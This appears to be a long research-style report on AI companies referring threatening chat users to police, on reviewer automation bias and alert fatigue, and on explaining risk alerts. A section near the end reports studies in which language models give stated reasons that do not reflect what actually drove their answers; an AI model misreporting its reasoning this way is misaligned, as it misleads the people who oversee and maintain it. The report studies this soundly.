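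Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office* describes other recent cases with different results. In San Antonio, Texas, police arrested a 22-year-old man after the FBI told them about messages to an Anthropic chatbot about a shooting at a nearby elementary school. In San Francisco, a user threatened Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and said he had bought a rifle. Anthropic notified the police, who did not arrest him. OpenAI reported another Florida man to the FBI over messages about killing his former girlfriend. He pleaded guilty to charges that included making written threats and received eight years' probation.

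Anthropic's published rules cover when it may share data, but not how reviewers decide whether to do so. Its privacy policy, in force since 10 September 2026, allows disclosure when the company believes in good faith that it is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". This standard is broader than OpenAI's because it covers property and does not require the harm to be imminent. "Any person" could include the user, so the wording would permit a referral for self-harm, although none of the cases described here was a self-harm referral.

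In its report on government requests, Anthropic defines an emergency more narrowly, as a danger of death or serious physical injury. It recorded no emergency requests from law enforcement in the second half of 2025. As Tom's Hardware points out, that count excludes referrals Anthropic makes on its own initiative, so outsiders know even less about how many people Anthropic reports than about how many OpenAI reports.

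### Arguments for and against a lower threshold

The main argument for reporting more cases is the scale of the harm that a report could prevent. Under the formula given earlier, the probability needed to justify acting falls as the benefit of a correct alarm rises, and preventing a mass shooting is about as large a benefit as any alert could bring. A referral can therefore make sense even when a school attack is unlikely.

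Police can also check things that a company can't, and they may already know that officers have been to the house or that someone there owns guns. In Tumbler Ridge, a report from OpenAI might have added little on its own, but it could have looked far more serious to an officer who remembered removing firearms from the home. The officer could have begun with a records check or a call to the family before deciding whether to send anyone. On this view, a company should not need to be almost certain before making a referral, because the police are better placed to judge the information.

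Patricia Peck, a Brazilian specialist in digital law, told the BBC that companies have an ethical duty, and sometimes a legal one, to act once there is a concrete threat with an identifiable victim, available means and an imminent risk. She also warned against monitoring everything. The farmer's messages might well meet this fairly demanding test, since he named his son and, according to the police, a date. Judging by what OpenAI has disclosed, Van Rootselaar's messages might not meet it.

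Those who want a higher threshold argue that referrals can harm people. OpenAI told the Journal that excessive reporting could cause distress, particularly to a young person and their family when police arrive unannounced. A company can ask the police to be careful but can't control what they do. After OpenAI contacted the FBI about the farmer, the Brazilian authorities decided to arrest him and keep him in custody.

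Fernandes worried more broadly that anyone could come under investigation because of how software had interpreted a conversation. She wanted safeguards to distinguish real threats from fantasy, venting and provocation. The fear of being reported might also stop people from talking about violent thoughts that they want help to resist. The Brazilian police officer who announced the farmer's arrest claimed that everything people tell an AI gets reported. A company that makes about 15 referrals a week plainly does not report everything, but people who believe the claim may keep quiet or move to a service that nobody monitors.

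Too many weak referrals could also harm the police's work. If a force receives one report a month, an officer can look into it properly, but if it receives fifty, officers may start to treat them all as routine, even the serious one.

Some of this disagreement is about the response rather than the threshold. A fairly low probability can justify a referral that leads a local officer to check old records, because it does little harm if it is wrong, but a referral that leads to an armed visit needs a much higher probability. OpenAI and Anthropic publish standards for contacting the police but no separate standards for different degrees of urgency.

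### Why one disaster cannot settle the threshold

The public knows about the Tumbler Ridge case because it ended in a massacre, but has no comparable view of the accounts that looked just as worrying and led to nothing. This makes it hard to judge from that case alone whether the threshold for calling the police was too high, though people naturally conclude that it was.

Suppose ten accounts in 2025 had looked as dangerous as Van Rootselaar's and one of the users went on to kill. Reporting all ten would have produced one true alert and nine false alarms, which most people would accept. If there had been 10,000 such accounts and still only one killer, reporting them all would have produced 9,999 false alarms. The messages in the known case would be the same either way. Reporting ten accounts is worthwhile if the benefit of a true alert is more than nine times the harm of a false one, but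 for 10,000 accounts it has to be more than 9,999 times the harm. When many lives are at stake, a quiet inquiry could still be justified, but sending armed officers to 10,000 homes would be much harder to defend.

The benefit of alerting the police also depends on how likely they are to stop the attack. In Tumbler Ridge, officers had already visited the home and temporarily taken guns away, and the attack still happened. A report from OpenAI might have led them to do more, but nobody can say how likely that was.

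The Texas teenager shows the difficulty. His pictures of himself with a gun and his map of the school seem at least as alarming as anything reported about the messages that OpenAI reviewed in June 2025. A threshold low enough to catch Van Rootselaar would probably have caught the teenager too. As far as OpenAI's employees know, he hasn't attacked anyone, though he may still have needed help.

The Brazilian case does not prove that the threshold is now too low either. Even if the farmer never meant any harm, several of the other people referred that quarter might have. Prevented attacks are also hard to recognise, because a person the police visit in time may look afterwards as if they were never going to act.

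OpenAI could test its current criteria on the accounts its staff banned for violence in 2025. It could remove anything that reveals what happened later, then ask reviewers to apply the criteria to every account. Van Rootselaar's would be included, preferably read by people who had not followed the news closely enough to recognise it. The results would show how many other people the company would have had to report to report her, and how often two reviewers reached the same decision about the same messages.

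## Automation bias and alert fatigue in human reviewers

Reviewers can rely on software too much or too little, and the same person could do both on one shift. A reviewer who relies on it too much may see a very high score on a man's post and send the police to him, when he was quoting a song. After fifty false alarms since midnight, a reviewer may dismiss the next alert after reading one line and miss the plan described further down.

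*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of error that automation bias produces. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output despite evidence against it. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the software did not flag it. Chat reviewers have little chance to make errors of omission because they see only flagged conversations. Errors of omission matter more where a person handles every case, flagged or not. A crisis line counsellor may ask fewer questions about suicide if the software has put a texter low in the queue, and a teacher may not mention a worrying essay because she assumes the school's monitoring software would have caught it.

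### Attention and trust

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, trace over-reliance largely to attention. People monitor an automated system poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. This happens to both experts and beginners, and simple practice does not fix it. Training and instructions do not reliably stop people from following a decision aid's mistakes either.

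People tend to check software less when they have come to trust it and other tasks, such as answering a ringing phone, need their attention. Once they stop checking, they also stop finding mistakes, so the software comes to seem more reliable than it is. Crisis reviewers seldom learn what happened to the people they read about, so they have little evidence to correct that impression.

People can also lose trust in software after seeing it make mistakes, a tendency called algorithm aversion. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where a person could in principle find the right answer, while most research on algorithm aversion concerns forecasts of what someone will do. A crisis reviewer makes both kinds of judgment, first deciding whether a message expresses a plan and then estimating how likely the writer is to act on it. The reviewer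 might therefore trust the software too much on the first question and too little on the second.

### How false alarms wear reviewers down

Some scepticism about alerts is reasonable. A reviewer should want more evidence before approving an alert when only 3 in 100 are true than when half are, but alert fatigue begins when the reviewer stops looking for that evidence.

Fatigue can cancel out the benefit of more sensitive software. In the earlier example of a service with a million weekly users, reviewers at the middle threshold identify 90 percent of the 1,350 true alerts each week, or 1,215. The low threshold raises the number of true alerts to 1,455, but it also raises the total number of alerts more than fourfold, from 11,335 to 51,380. If the extra reading makes reviewers careless and they identify only 80 percent of the true alerts, they find 1,164, fewer than before. Reviewers find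 more true alerts at the low threshold only if they identify more than about 83.5 percent of them.

### Blame and effort

A reviewer who dismisses an alert is named in the record if the person dies, but one who passes on a false alarm may never hear about the needless police visit that follows. At the earlier benefit-to-harm ratio of 20 to 1, a service would want its staff to act when the probability is above 4.8 percent. A reviewer who fears blame for a death may behave as if the ratio were 500 to 1 and act above 0.2 percent.

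Fear of blame can also push reviewers towards whatever the software recommends, because overruling it leaves them without the score as a defence. A reviewer who follows the score can point to it if a visit turns out to be needless, or if someone whose alert was dismissed later comes to harm.

The effort of escalating an alert may counteract a reviewer's fear of being blamed for dismissing it. If dismissing an alert takes one click but escalating it requires a written report and a phone call, a tired reviewer with a long queue has a reason to dismiss it, especially if a manager counts alerts per hour. Reviewers will probably escalate dramatic messages to protect themselves and skim ambiguous ones to save time.

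### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

The medical dispatch centre in Copenhagen ran a randomised trial of machine alerts for cardiac arrest. The nurses and paramedics who answer calls there have to recognise over the phone that someone's heart has stopped so they can tell the caller how to give CPR. Software analysed each call and updated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, it could show an alert on the dispatcher's main screen.

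In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) randomised 5,242 calls that the software had flagged between September 2018 and December 2019. Dispatchers saw the alerts for one group of calls, while the software recorded but did not display them for the other. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they heeded it they had to immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician.

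The main analysis covered 654 cardiac arrests that a national registry later confirmed. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1 percent) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5 percent) when they did not, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.15). Dispatchers in both groups took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest, although the software had usually flagged it about 20 seconds earlier. In 22 calls, the dispatcher failed to recognise an arrest that the software had flagged on the screen.

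Dispatchers made little use of the alerts, and Blomberg and colleagues did not measure why. Alert fatigue may be the reason, since 82 percent of the alerts that dispatchers saw were false alarms. But dispatchers may also have distrusted the software from the first day, or been too busy with the caller to look at the screen. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence* notes that the tool gave no reasons for its alerts, which may also have made them easier to ignore. A response that weakened month by month would have pointed to fatigue, but the trial's results combine all sixteen months.

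The trial also had little room to show a benefit, because dispatchers without the alert already recognised 90.5 percent of the arrests in flagged calls. Even perfect recognition would have added only 9.5 percentage points, less than the 10-point difference that Blomberg and colleagues had sized the trial to detect. Across all the calls that the software processed, dispatchers recognised 77.5 percent of arrests and the software 85 percent. The dispatchers' higher rate on flagged calls suggests that they and the software tended to find the same cases, contrary to the assumption that their errors are independent. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the alert's effect runs from 2 points worse to 7 points better, so the trial does not rule out a modest benefit.

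If dispatchers had followed every alert, they would have recognised another 54 arrests across the two groups, but they would also have sent a full emergency response to 1,519 more calls where nobody's heart had stopped. That is about 28 needless responses for each additional arrest recognised. A health service might well accept this ratio for cardiac arrest, where minutes matter and an unneeded ambulance does little harm to the patient. It would be much harder to justify for police visits to people who had expressed suicidal thoughts.

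### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them software that used public records to score the family's risk from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's risk of removal from the home was 18 or more, the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation.

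The county later discovered that the software had been miscalculating some scores, partly because database queries had wrongly returned zeros for details of a family's history. The county disclosed the fault, and De-Arteaga and colleagues used it to study what workers did when the software was wrong. They compared the score each worker saw with the score the model should have produced, using 11,802 reports from before and after the software was introduced.

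The workers took the software into account. They still sent about 45 percent of reports for investigation, but they chose different ones. Among reports that would have scored 18 or above if calculated correctly, the share they sent for investigation rose from 58 to 71 percent.

Workers were good at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent on for investigation nearly 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the others. The investigations mostly supported these decisions. More than half of the underestimated reports that workers sent on led to services for the family, compared with 15 percent of the others in that range.

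Workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all reports that the software marked as needing a supervisor's approval to close, and 57 percent of those it had marked by mistake. Below the highest scores, overestimates made no clear difference to their decisions. Fear of missing an abused child could explain this pattern. It could also be easier to notice that a serious family history is missing from a score than to see that a high score has no basis. Investigating some of the wrongly marked reports may also have been sensible, since a miscalculated score does not prove that a child was safe.

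De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the workers did as well as they did. They knew what the caller had said, could look up the family's original records and had learned the job before the software existed. The software also displayed only a number. A summary of the facts behind that number might have helped workers find the fault, or might have discouraged them from opening the records. The study was retrospective, so it cannot show which of these conditions mattered.

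A reviewer at a chat company lacks most of these advantages. The hotline workers did best at catching cases that the software had scored too low, which they could do because they saw every report. Chat reviewers see only flagged conversations, so they mainly have to reject false alarms, which the hotline workers did less well.

### VioGén and the 95 percent figure

When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, Spanish police use software called VioGén to assess whether he is likely to attack her again. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, describes the version that police adopted in 2019. An officer answered 35 yes-or-no questions about the case, and the software added up the weighted answers to give one of five risk levels. The level determined how much police protection the woman received. Officers could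 raise the level but not lower it.

Officers kept the computed level in 95 percent of cases, according to an old figure that Eticas took from a work published in 2014. The figure measures only agreement, so it does not by itself show automation bias, though people often cite it as evidence. If the software was right 95 percent of the time, the officers might have been making excellent decisions. To find out, researchers would have to compare later attacks on women whose level an officer had raised with later attacks on women whose level stayed the same. If officers were already unable to lower a level in 2014, the figure also counts as agreement every case in which an officer thought the level was too high.

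Fear of blame for a missed case does not explain the 95 percent very well, because the obvious way to avoid blame was to raise the level. Trust in the software or lack of time seems more plausible. Eticas cites a 2020 observation that officers relied more on the computed level when the Covid-19 pandemic increased their workload, but had no data on how this affected the women's safety.

The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprinted New York Times investigation, describes a case in which police trusted a low risk score. In Madrid in 2022, VioGén rated Lobna Hemid's risk as low, the police accepted the rating, and she went home without further protection. Her husband left custody the next day and killed her seven weeks later. Even an accurate system would miss some future attacks among the about 29,000 active cases classed as low risk in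 2021, so her death does not by itself show that VioGén was inaccurate. But the officers ended their inquiry that night because of the rating, although they could have raised it.

Spain has since revised the system. Police began using VioGén 2 in October 2024. In January 2025, the government announced a major overhaul after questions about the system's effectiveness (*Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, The Star, 2025). A senior official signed the new rules, the Interior Ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), that month, and they took effect on 1 July (*The new protocol adapts the operating procedure*, Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory, 2025).

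El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género* reports that the new model no longer has the "no apreciado" (no appreciable risk) level. Nearly half of the active cases had that rating in 2021. Officers can no longer take it as a sign that a woman who has just reported violence is safe. This change alone would not have helped Hemid, whose rating was one level higher.

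### Reviewing what a language model writes

The Copenhagen dispatchers, the hotline workers and the Spanish police worked with an alert, a score or a risk level. A language model can also give a reviewer a written summary or pick out passages from a conversation. This saves time, but the reviewer may read only what the model selected. If the model leaves out the message in which a user says she is writing a novel, the remaining passages can look like a confession.

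In the 2026 study of British police logs described earlier, human reviewers agreed with more than 96 percent of a language model's labels indicating no sign of vulnerability. As with VioGén, high agreement can come from accurate labels, deferential reviewers or both. The reviewers also rejected many of the model's uncertain labels, so they were not simply accepting everything. Having reviewers judge the text before they see the model's label is a much better test.

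### Whether oversight rules give false comfort

Ben Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He says that the policies still rely on people to catch mistakes, and therefore make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty or controversial software, give the public a false sense of security, and let agencies and their suppliers blame the person who was supposed to be in charge.

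If Green is right, adding a reviewer to a poor system can be worse than adding nobody. A school district that would never let software send police to a pupil's home might allow it once the vendor promises that a trained person will check every alert. If that person has thirty seconds per alert and approves nearly all of them, the district has accepted almost the same system it would have refused.

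The hotline study is the best evidence against the first flaw, and Green himself cites it as contrary evidence. Workers in a real agency, making serious decisions, corrected some of the software's mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that agencies should let people contradict the software, and that full automation would have been riskier. If the county had acted on every score automatically, the wrong zeros would have led directly to wrong decisions about children.

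This reply is strongest for mistakes that reviewers can check against other evidence. A hotline worker could open a record and find the history that the software had counted as zero, but a chat reviewer deciding whether a threat is a joke usually has only the text that the software had.

Green would still allow human review, but an agency would first have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that its proposed form of oversight works, and then obtain approval through democratic public review before adopting it. The hotline could offer evidence of this kind, at least for scores that were too low. When nobody has tested the reviewers, Green would make the agency prove that they can catch mistakes, whereas most of the policies he criticises rest on the assumption that they can. His position seems safer for crisis alerts, because a reviewer's approval can send police to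 someone's door.

### Remedies

If a reviewer records a judgement before seeing the score, the score cannot influence that judgement. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that instructions alone do not prevent automation bias, which is a reason to prefer this method to telling reviewers to be careful. The service should keep both the first and the final judgement, so that it can check whether seeing the score improves decisions or only brings them closer to the software's. The method is limited in crisis review because reviewers know that the software has flagged everything in their queue. Mixing in unflagged conversations would hide which ones were flagged, but it would reduce privacy, as described earlier.

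Services can also plant test cases with known answers in the queue, much as airport software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags. Planted cases help measure whether reviewers are still paying attention, and they make emergencies seem less rare. The test cases should include convincing false alarms, and some should carry a deliberately wrong score, which would reproduce the Allegheny fault without putting anyone at risk.

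A few tests give only a rough estimate of the share of emergencies a reviewer catches. Someone who catches 18 of 20 planted emergencies has a catch rate of 90 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 70 to 97 percent. Catching 90 of 100 narrows the interval to between 83 and 94 percent, but reading 100 cases takes more than eight hours at five minutes each. The service must also make sure that planted cases cannot reach the police, and reviewers will learn to recognise the tests if they all sound alike.

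The evidence for limiting workloads is indirect. Experiments link over-reliance to competing tasks and time pressure, and the Spanish observation from the pandemic is consistent with this, but none of it shows how many alerts an hour a crisis reviewer can handle safely. A limit also requires more staff. In the worked example, allowing seven and a half minutes per alert instead of five would raise the number of reviewers needed from about 31 to 47. Without the extra reviewers, the service would have to accept longer waits or raise the software's threshold and miss more people. The service could find a suitable limit by comparing reviewers' results on planted cases early and late in a shift.

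Many services require a written reason only when a reviewer disagrees with the software, which makes agreeing easier. Allegheny County similarly required a supervisor's approval to close a high-scoring report. Workers still closed about a third of those reports, though the extra step may have discouraged some from disagreeing. Asking for a short reason both to act on an alert and to dismiss it would make the effort more equal. Research on automation bias offers some support for this, since people rely less on software when they expect to answer to others for their decisions. But a tired reviewer can paste "no immediate risk" into every form. A better rule would require the reviewer to point to something in the conversation that the alert did not quote.

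None of these changes can be judged by how often reviewers agree with the software. The next table compares three kinds of reviewer on the 11,335 alerts in the worked example, of which 1,350 are true.

| Reviewer | True alerts kept | False alarms rejected | Agreement with the software | Decisions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 95% | 15% | 94% |
| Passes everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 12% |
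| Dismisses everything | 0% | 100% | 0% | 88% |

The careful reviewer agrees with the software only 15 percent of the time, because most of the alerts are false. A manager who rewarded agreement would prefer the reviewer who passes every alert. Counting correct decisions is misleading in the same way as the accuracy figures discussed earlier, because a reviewer who dismissed every alert unread would be right 88 percent of the time. A service therefore has to report the first two columns separately.

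Both require a correct answer that doesn't depend on the software or the reviewer's decision. For planted cases, the answer is already known. For real alerts, the service can ask a clinician to reread a random sample of passed and dismissed cases without seeing the score or the first reviewer's decision. It can also ask the police or the family what they found, but only if someone contacted the person.

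## What explanations can and cannot tell a reviewer

Many developers try to help reviewers catch the software's mistakes by attaching an explanation to each alert. "Explanation" can mean several different things, some of which a reviewer can check much more easily than others.

| Kind of explanation | Invented example | What the reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| The passage that set off the alert | "I said goodbye to my sister", highlighted | What the passage means in the whole conversation |
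| The features that raised the score | Diagnosis of depression, +5 points | Whether the record is correct and up to date |
| A language model's stated reasons | "The user has a plan and is alone" | Whether the conversation supports each claim |
| A justification for intervening | "Call her sister, because she has stopped replying" | Whether the facts meet the service's written criteria |

When a keyword list triggers an alert, the highlighted word is exactly what caused it, but with a neural network, other software has to estimate which words mattered. One common method, LIME, alters the text many times, records how the score changes and fits a simple model to the results. The estimate may be wrong, but the reviewer can still read the passage and decide whether it is worrying.

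An explanation that justifies intervening must include information that the other explanations lack. For example, a passage can show that a woman wrote about having pills, but it can't show whether calling her sister would do more good than harm.

### A worked example of feature attribution

Health-record models often produce a list of the features that raised a patient's score. Developers commonly calculate each feature's contribution with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. In a risk model, the features are the players and the score is the result. The calculation adds the features one at a time, records how much each changes the score, and averages those changes over every possible order.

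Suppose a model estimates a patient's chance of attempting suicide within 90 days. The patient was diagnosed with recurrent depression six years ago and missed an appointment last week.

| What the model knows about her | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither fact | 1% |
| The diagnosis only | 5% |
| The missed appointment only | 2% |
| Both | 8% |

If the diagnosis comes first, it adds 4 points and the appointment then adds 3. If the appointment comes first, it adds 1 point and the diagnosis then adds 6. The Shapley values are the averages:

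- Diagnosis: (4 + 6) / 2 = 5 points
- Missed appointment: (3 + 1) / 2 = 2 points

The features' contributions add up to the 7 percentage points between the starting score of 1 percent and her score of 8 percent. Twenty features could be ordered in more than two quintillion ways, so software uses shortcuts or samples some of the orders.

The list correctly describes how the model reached 8 percent, but it doesn't show that depression causes five-sevenths of her danger, or that treating it would reduce her risk by 5 points. If a clerk had put another patient's diagnosis in her file, the model would still give it 5 points. A clinician who knew her might notice that mistake, which is one benefit of the list.

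The values also depend on whom the software compares her with. If the comparison group were patients with her diagnosis who had kept their appointments, the starting score would be 5 percent. The diagnosis would contribute nothing, and the missed appointment would contribute 3 points. Her score and her actual danger would not change.

In the original list, the old diagnosis comes first but doesn't help the clinician decide what to do today. The patient's own earlier score is a more useful comparison. It was 5 percent before she missed the appointment and is 8 percent now, so the missed appointment explains the whole increase. The clinician could call her and ask why she didn't come.

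Explanations from real models can be even less practical. *Explainable artificial intelligence models for predicting risk of suicide* describes a model built on health data from Quebec. Its five most influential features included age and two regional health budgets, and a clinician can't change any of these for a patient. In *Machine learning strategies for predicting pediatric suicidal behaviors*, a study from a Brazilian emergency setting, agitation tended to lower the predicted risk of an attempt. This is a pattern among the patients in the data, and a doctor who took it as reassurance about an agitated child could make a serious mistake.

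For *Implementing Machine Learning Models for Suicide Risk Prediction in Clinical Practice*, Bentley, Zuromski and colleagues (2022) held ten focus groups with 40 staff at a Boston hospital. People in all ten groups wanted to know which features had raised a patient's risk score, and people in nine wanted to see how the score had changed over time. The researchers warned that staff might mistake the features for causes and assume that treating one would lower the risk.

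Hiding the predictors causes problems too. Yarborough, Stumbo and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare*, interviewed clinicians and administrators at three American health systems, two of which were trying out a model that did not show its predictors. Some clinicians couldn't understand why the model flagged certain patients but not others with many past attempts. At one system, the same people kept appearing on a weekly list although nothing important had changed. One case manager suspected that the model was reacting to new medication or extra providers, which for some patients were signs of progress. A note of what had changed since the last review would have addressed much of this confusion.

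### Do explanations help people catch errors?

An explanation can persuade a reviewer to accept an alert without making the reviewer any better at spotting a false one. Researchers therefore need to measure separately how people respond to correct advice and to incorrect advice.

In a randomised study published in JAMA in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Their accuracy was 73 percent without AI. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 percentage points without an explanation, and by 9.1 points with one that highlighted parts of the X-ray. The difference of 2.3 points was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the explanations may have had a modest benefit.

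The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that explanations showed clinicians when a model was relying on irrelevant information, such as low bone density. The explanations contained the evidence needed to catch the bias, but clinicians mostly did not recover from the model's bad advice.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested explanations written in ordinary language. High school graduates judged an AI's answers to science and maths problems that were mostly too hard for them to solve. Half the answers were wrong. Each group of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation.

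| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

One-sided arguments made people more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong. Only the people who saw both sides accepted more correct answers and clearly fewer wrong ones than those who saw the answer alone. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a gap of 7 points could easily be due to chance. The group with no explanation had the highest share of accepted answers that were wrong, which is how the paper defines "false trust", yet the paper claims that reasoning and one-sided arguments increase it.

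In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that used both photographs and specifications. Some participants could see the AI's conclusion from each source. They followed its advice more often when the two conclusions agreed, although agreement was, by design, unrelated to whether the advice was right. Seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions. Written explanations improved accuracy by making people follow the advice more often, but did not make them better at rejecting mistakes.

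Following advice more often improves accuracy when the advice is usually right. The car-price AI was right 75 percent of the time, but only 12 percent of the crisis alerts in the worked example are true. Suppose an explanation makes the reviewer 5 percentage points more likely to pass any alert, true or false. The reviewer then passes 95 percent of the true alerts instead of 90 percent, and 10 percent of the false ones instead of 5 percent. The reviewer finds about 68 more people at risk but also passes 499 more false alarms, and the share of passed alerts that are true falls from 71 to 56 percent.

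In some experiments, explanations have helped people decide when to rely on an AI. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with help from an AI. They recovered from 27.5 percent of its mistakes when they saw only its answers, and from 47.5 percent when they also saw explanations from a language model. With explanations, they also agreed with more of its correct answers. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones.

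One likely reason for the difference is that people can check only some explanations. An LSAT question contains the text needed to test an argument about it, but someone who can't do the physics can't tell a sound derivation from a fluent mistake. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier research that supports this view. A crisis reviewer can look for the message to check a claim that a user mentioned pills, but can't check a claim that the user is likely to act tonight.

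Expertise may help reviewers resist wrong advice, but the evidence conflicts. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on diagnosing skin conditions in which explanations increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced doctors resisted wrong advice better. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, the more experienced clinicians followed the software more. That study had only ten participants. None of these experiments involved crisis alerts, so a service would have to test its own explanations on its own reviewers.

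### A language model's stated reasons

A language model can write an explanation of why it flagged a conversation. Researchers call the explanation faithful if it reflects what led to the model's answer. An unfaithful explanation can still sound convincing, because the model is good at writing plausible text.

*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) summarises a well-known demonstration by Turpin and colleagues, who found that adding misleading cues to questions, such as a suggested wrong answer, could change a model's answer without changing the reasons it gave. A crisis classifier could have the same fault. If its instructions mentioned that a user had an earlier alert, this might make it more likely to issue another, while its stated reasons referred only to the user's current messages.

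Newer models that write out long reasoning before they answer seem to explain their answers more faithfully, but not reliably. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which three such models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though the study tested only one kind of misleading hint. It also cites evidence that a model's reasoning can look faithful and still leave out a key factor. Reviews disagree on the effect of model size. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* reports that larger models are generally more faithful, while *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that they seem less so. The latter concludes that faithfulness varies too much with the task and the model's training to be a stable signal. It adds that training rewards models for giving reasons that people find satisfactory, which may not be the reasons behind their answers.

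Developers can test a model's stated reason by changing the fact it called decisive and checking whether its answer changes as the reasoning implies, an approach described in *Position* (2026). If a model says it flagged a conversation because the user said goodbye to her sister, the developer can delete that message and run the model again. A large fall in the score supports the explanation. If the score stays the same, the message may not have mattered, or the rest of the conversation may have been enough to raise the alert. The developer should run each version several times, since a model can give different answers to identical text.

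A reviewer can use the reasons stated for a single alert as a guide to which messages to read. Those reasons may point to a real plan even if they don't reflect how the model produced the alert. If they are faithful to the model's process, they may reveal that a joke triggered the alert. Faithfulness matters more to the people who maintain the system, because they will fix the wrong thing if they believe a false account of its mistakes.

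### Interpretable models, validation or explanation

Researchers disagree about how to respond to these weaknesses. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that for serious decisions, developers should use models that people can interpret directly, rather than build models nobody can understand and then try to explain them. The logistic regression described earlier can be interpreted directly if it has few enough features for a person to follow.

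In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explanation methods can fail for individual patients. They caution against requiring explanations for models in clinical use, and argue that developers should instead test models rigorously, both on their own data and on data from elsewhere. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* makes a similar case against requiring after-the-fact explanations of black-box models.

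Defenders of explanation reply that testing cannot prevent every loss of control once a model is in use. In *To explain or not to explain?*, Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022) make a more limited case for explanation, using the Copenhagen cardiac arrest software as their example. The software gave no reasons for its alerts, so a dispatcher who disagreed with one had nothing to weigh against their own judgement and could only obey or ignore it. Amann and colleagues suggest highlighting the important phrases from the call. They would still require clinical testing, and they want developers to test the explanations too.

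The three positions have different consequences for a reviewer with an hour to decide on an alert. Rudin's proposal works well for health records. The reviewer could see the exact calculation, and the earlier comparison by Shortreed and colleagues suggests that a simpler model would lose little accuracy. *Developing a Tool for Identifying Clinical Risk From Free-Text Clinical Records* shows that the approach can also work for clinicians' notes. Its logistic regression raised the risk rating for terms such as "hopeless" and lowered it for "supportive family", and anyone could inspect the weights.

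Interpretable models are harder to apply to chats, where meaning depends heavily on context. Crisis Text Line's keyword list was interpretable, but it missed a texter who was walking towards a bridge. Interpretability also doesn't guarantee that people will notice mistakes. Amann and colleagues cite experiments in which a transparent model made users less likely to notice its errors, possibly because they had too much information to process.

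Ghassemi and colleagues' preferred remedy is validation, which has to happen long before an alert arrives. Validation can give the reviewer a reason to trust or doubt the software in general, and without it nobody knows whether the alerts are worth reading. But if validation shows that 12 percent of alerts are true, the reviewer still has to work out whether this alert is one of them.

An explanation can help a reviewer decide how to respond to an alert if it leads them to evidence quickly. A reviewer can read a highlighted message in seconds, but a chart of 20 Shapley values could take up much of a five-minute review. For alerts about text, the best choice is therefore a well-tested model that shows the relevant messages, even if nobody can fully explain its score. For health records, developers should have to show that a complex model is much more accurate before they choose it over one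 that clinicians can read.

### When the vendor keeps the answer secret

Reviewers may lack an explanation even when the software is simple. A vendor that uses a list of 50 keywords could explain every alert and still refuse to show the list to the schools that buy its product. *The regulation of artificial intelligence for health in Brazil* distinguishes this secrecy from the opacity of a system that is too complex to understand. Better explanation methods can make complex systems easier to understand, but a company can still refuse to disclose how its software works.

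Amann and colleagues note that the Copenhagen model is proprietary, so unless the vendor cooperates, outsiders can only use general methods such as LIME to explain it. *The reasons hospitals have an algorithmic aversion*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that hospital IT teams often cannot see an AI tool's input data or source code, and may not know which data the developer used to train it.

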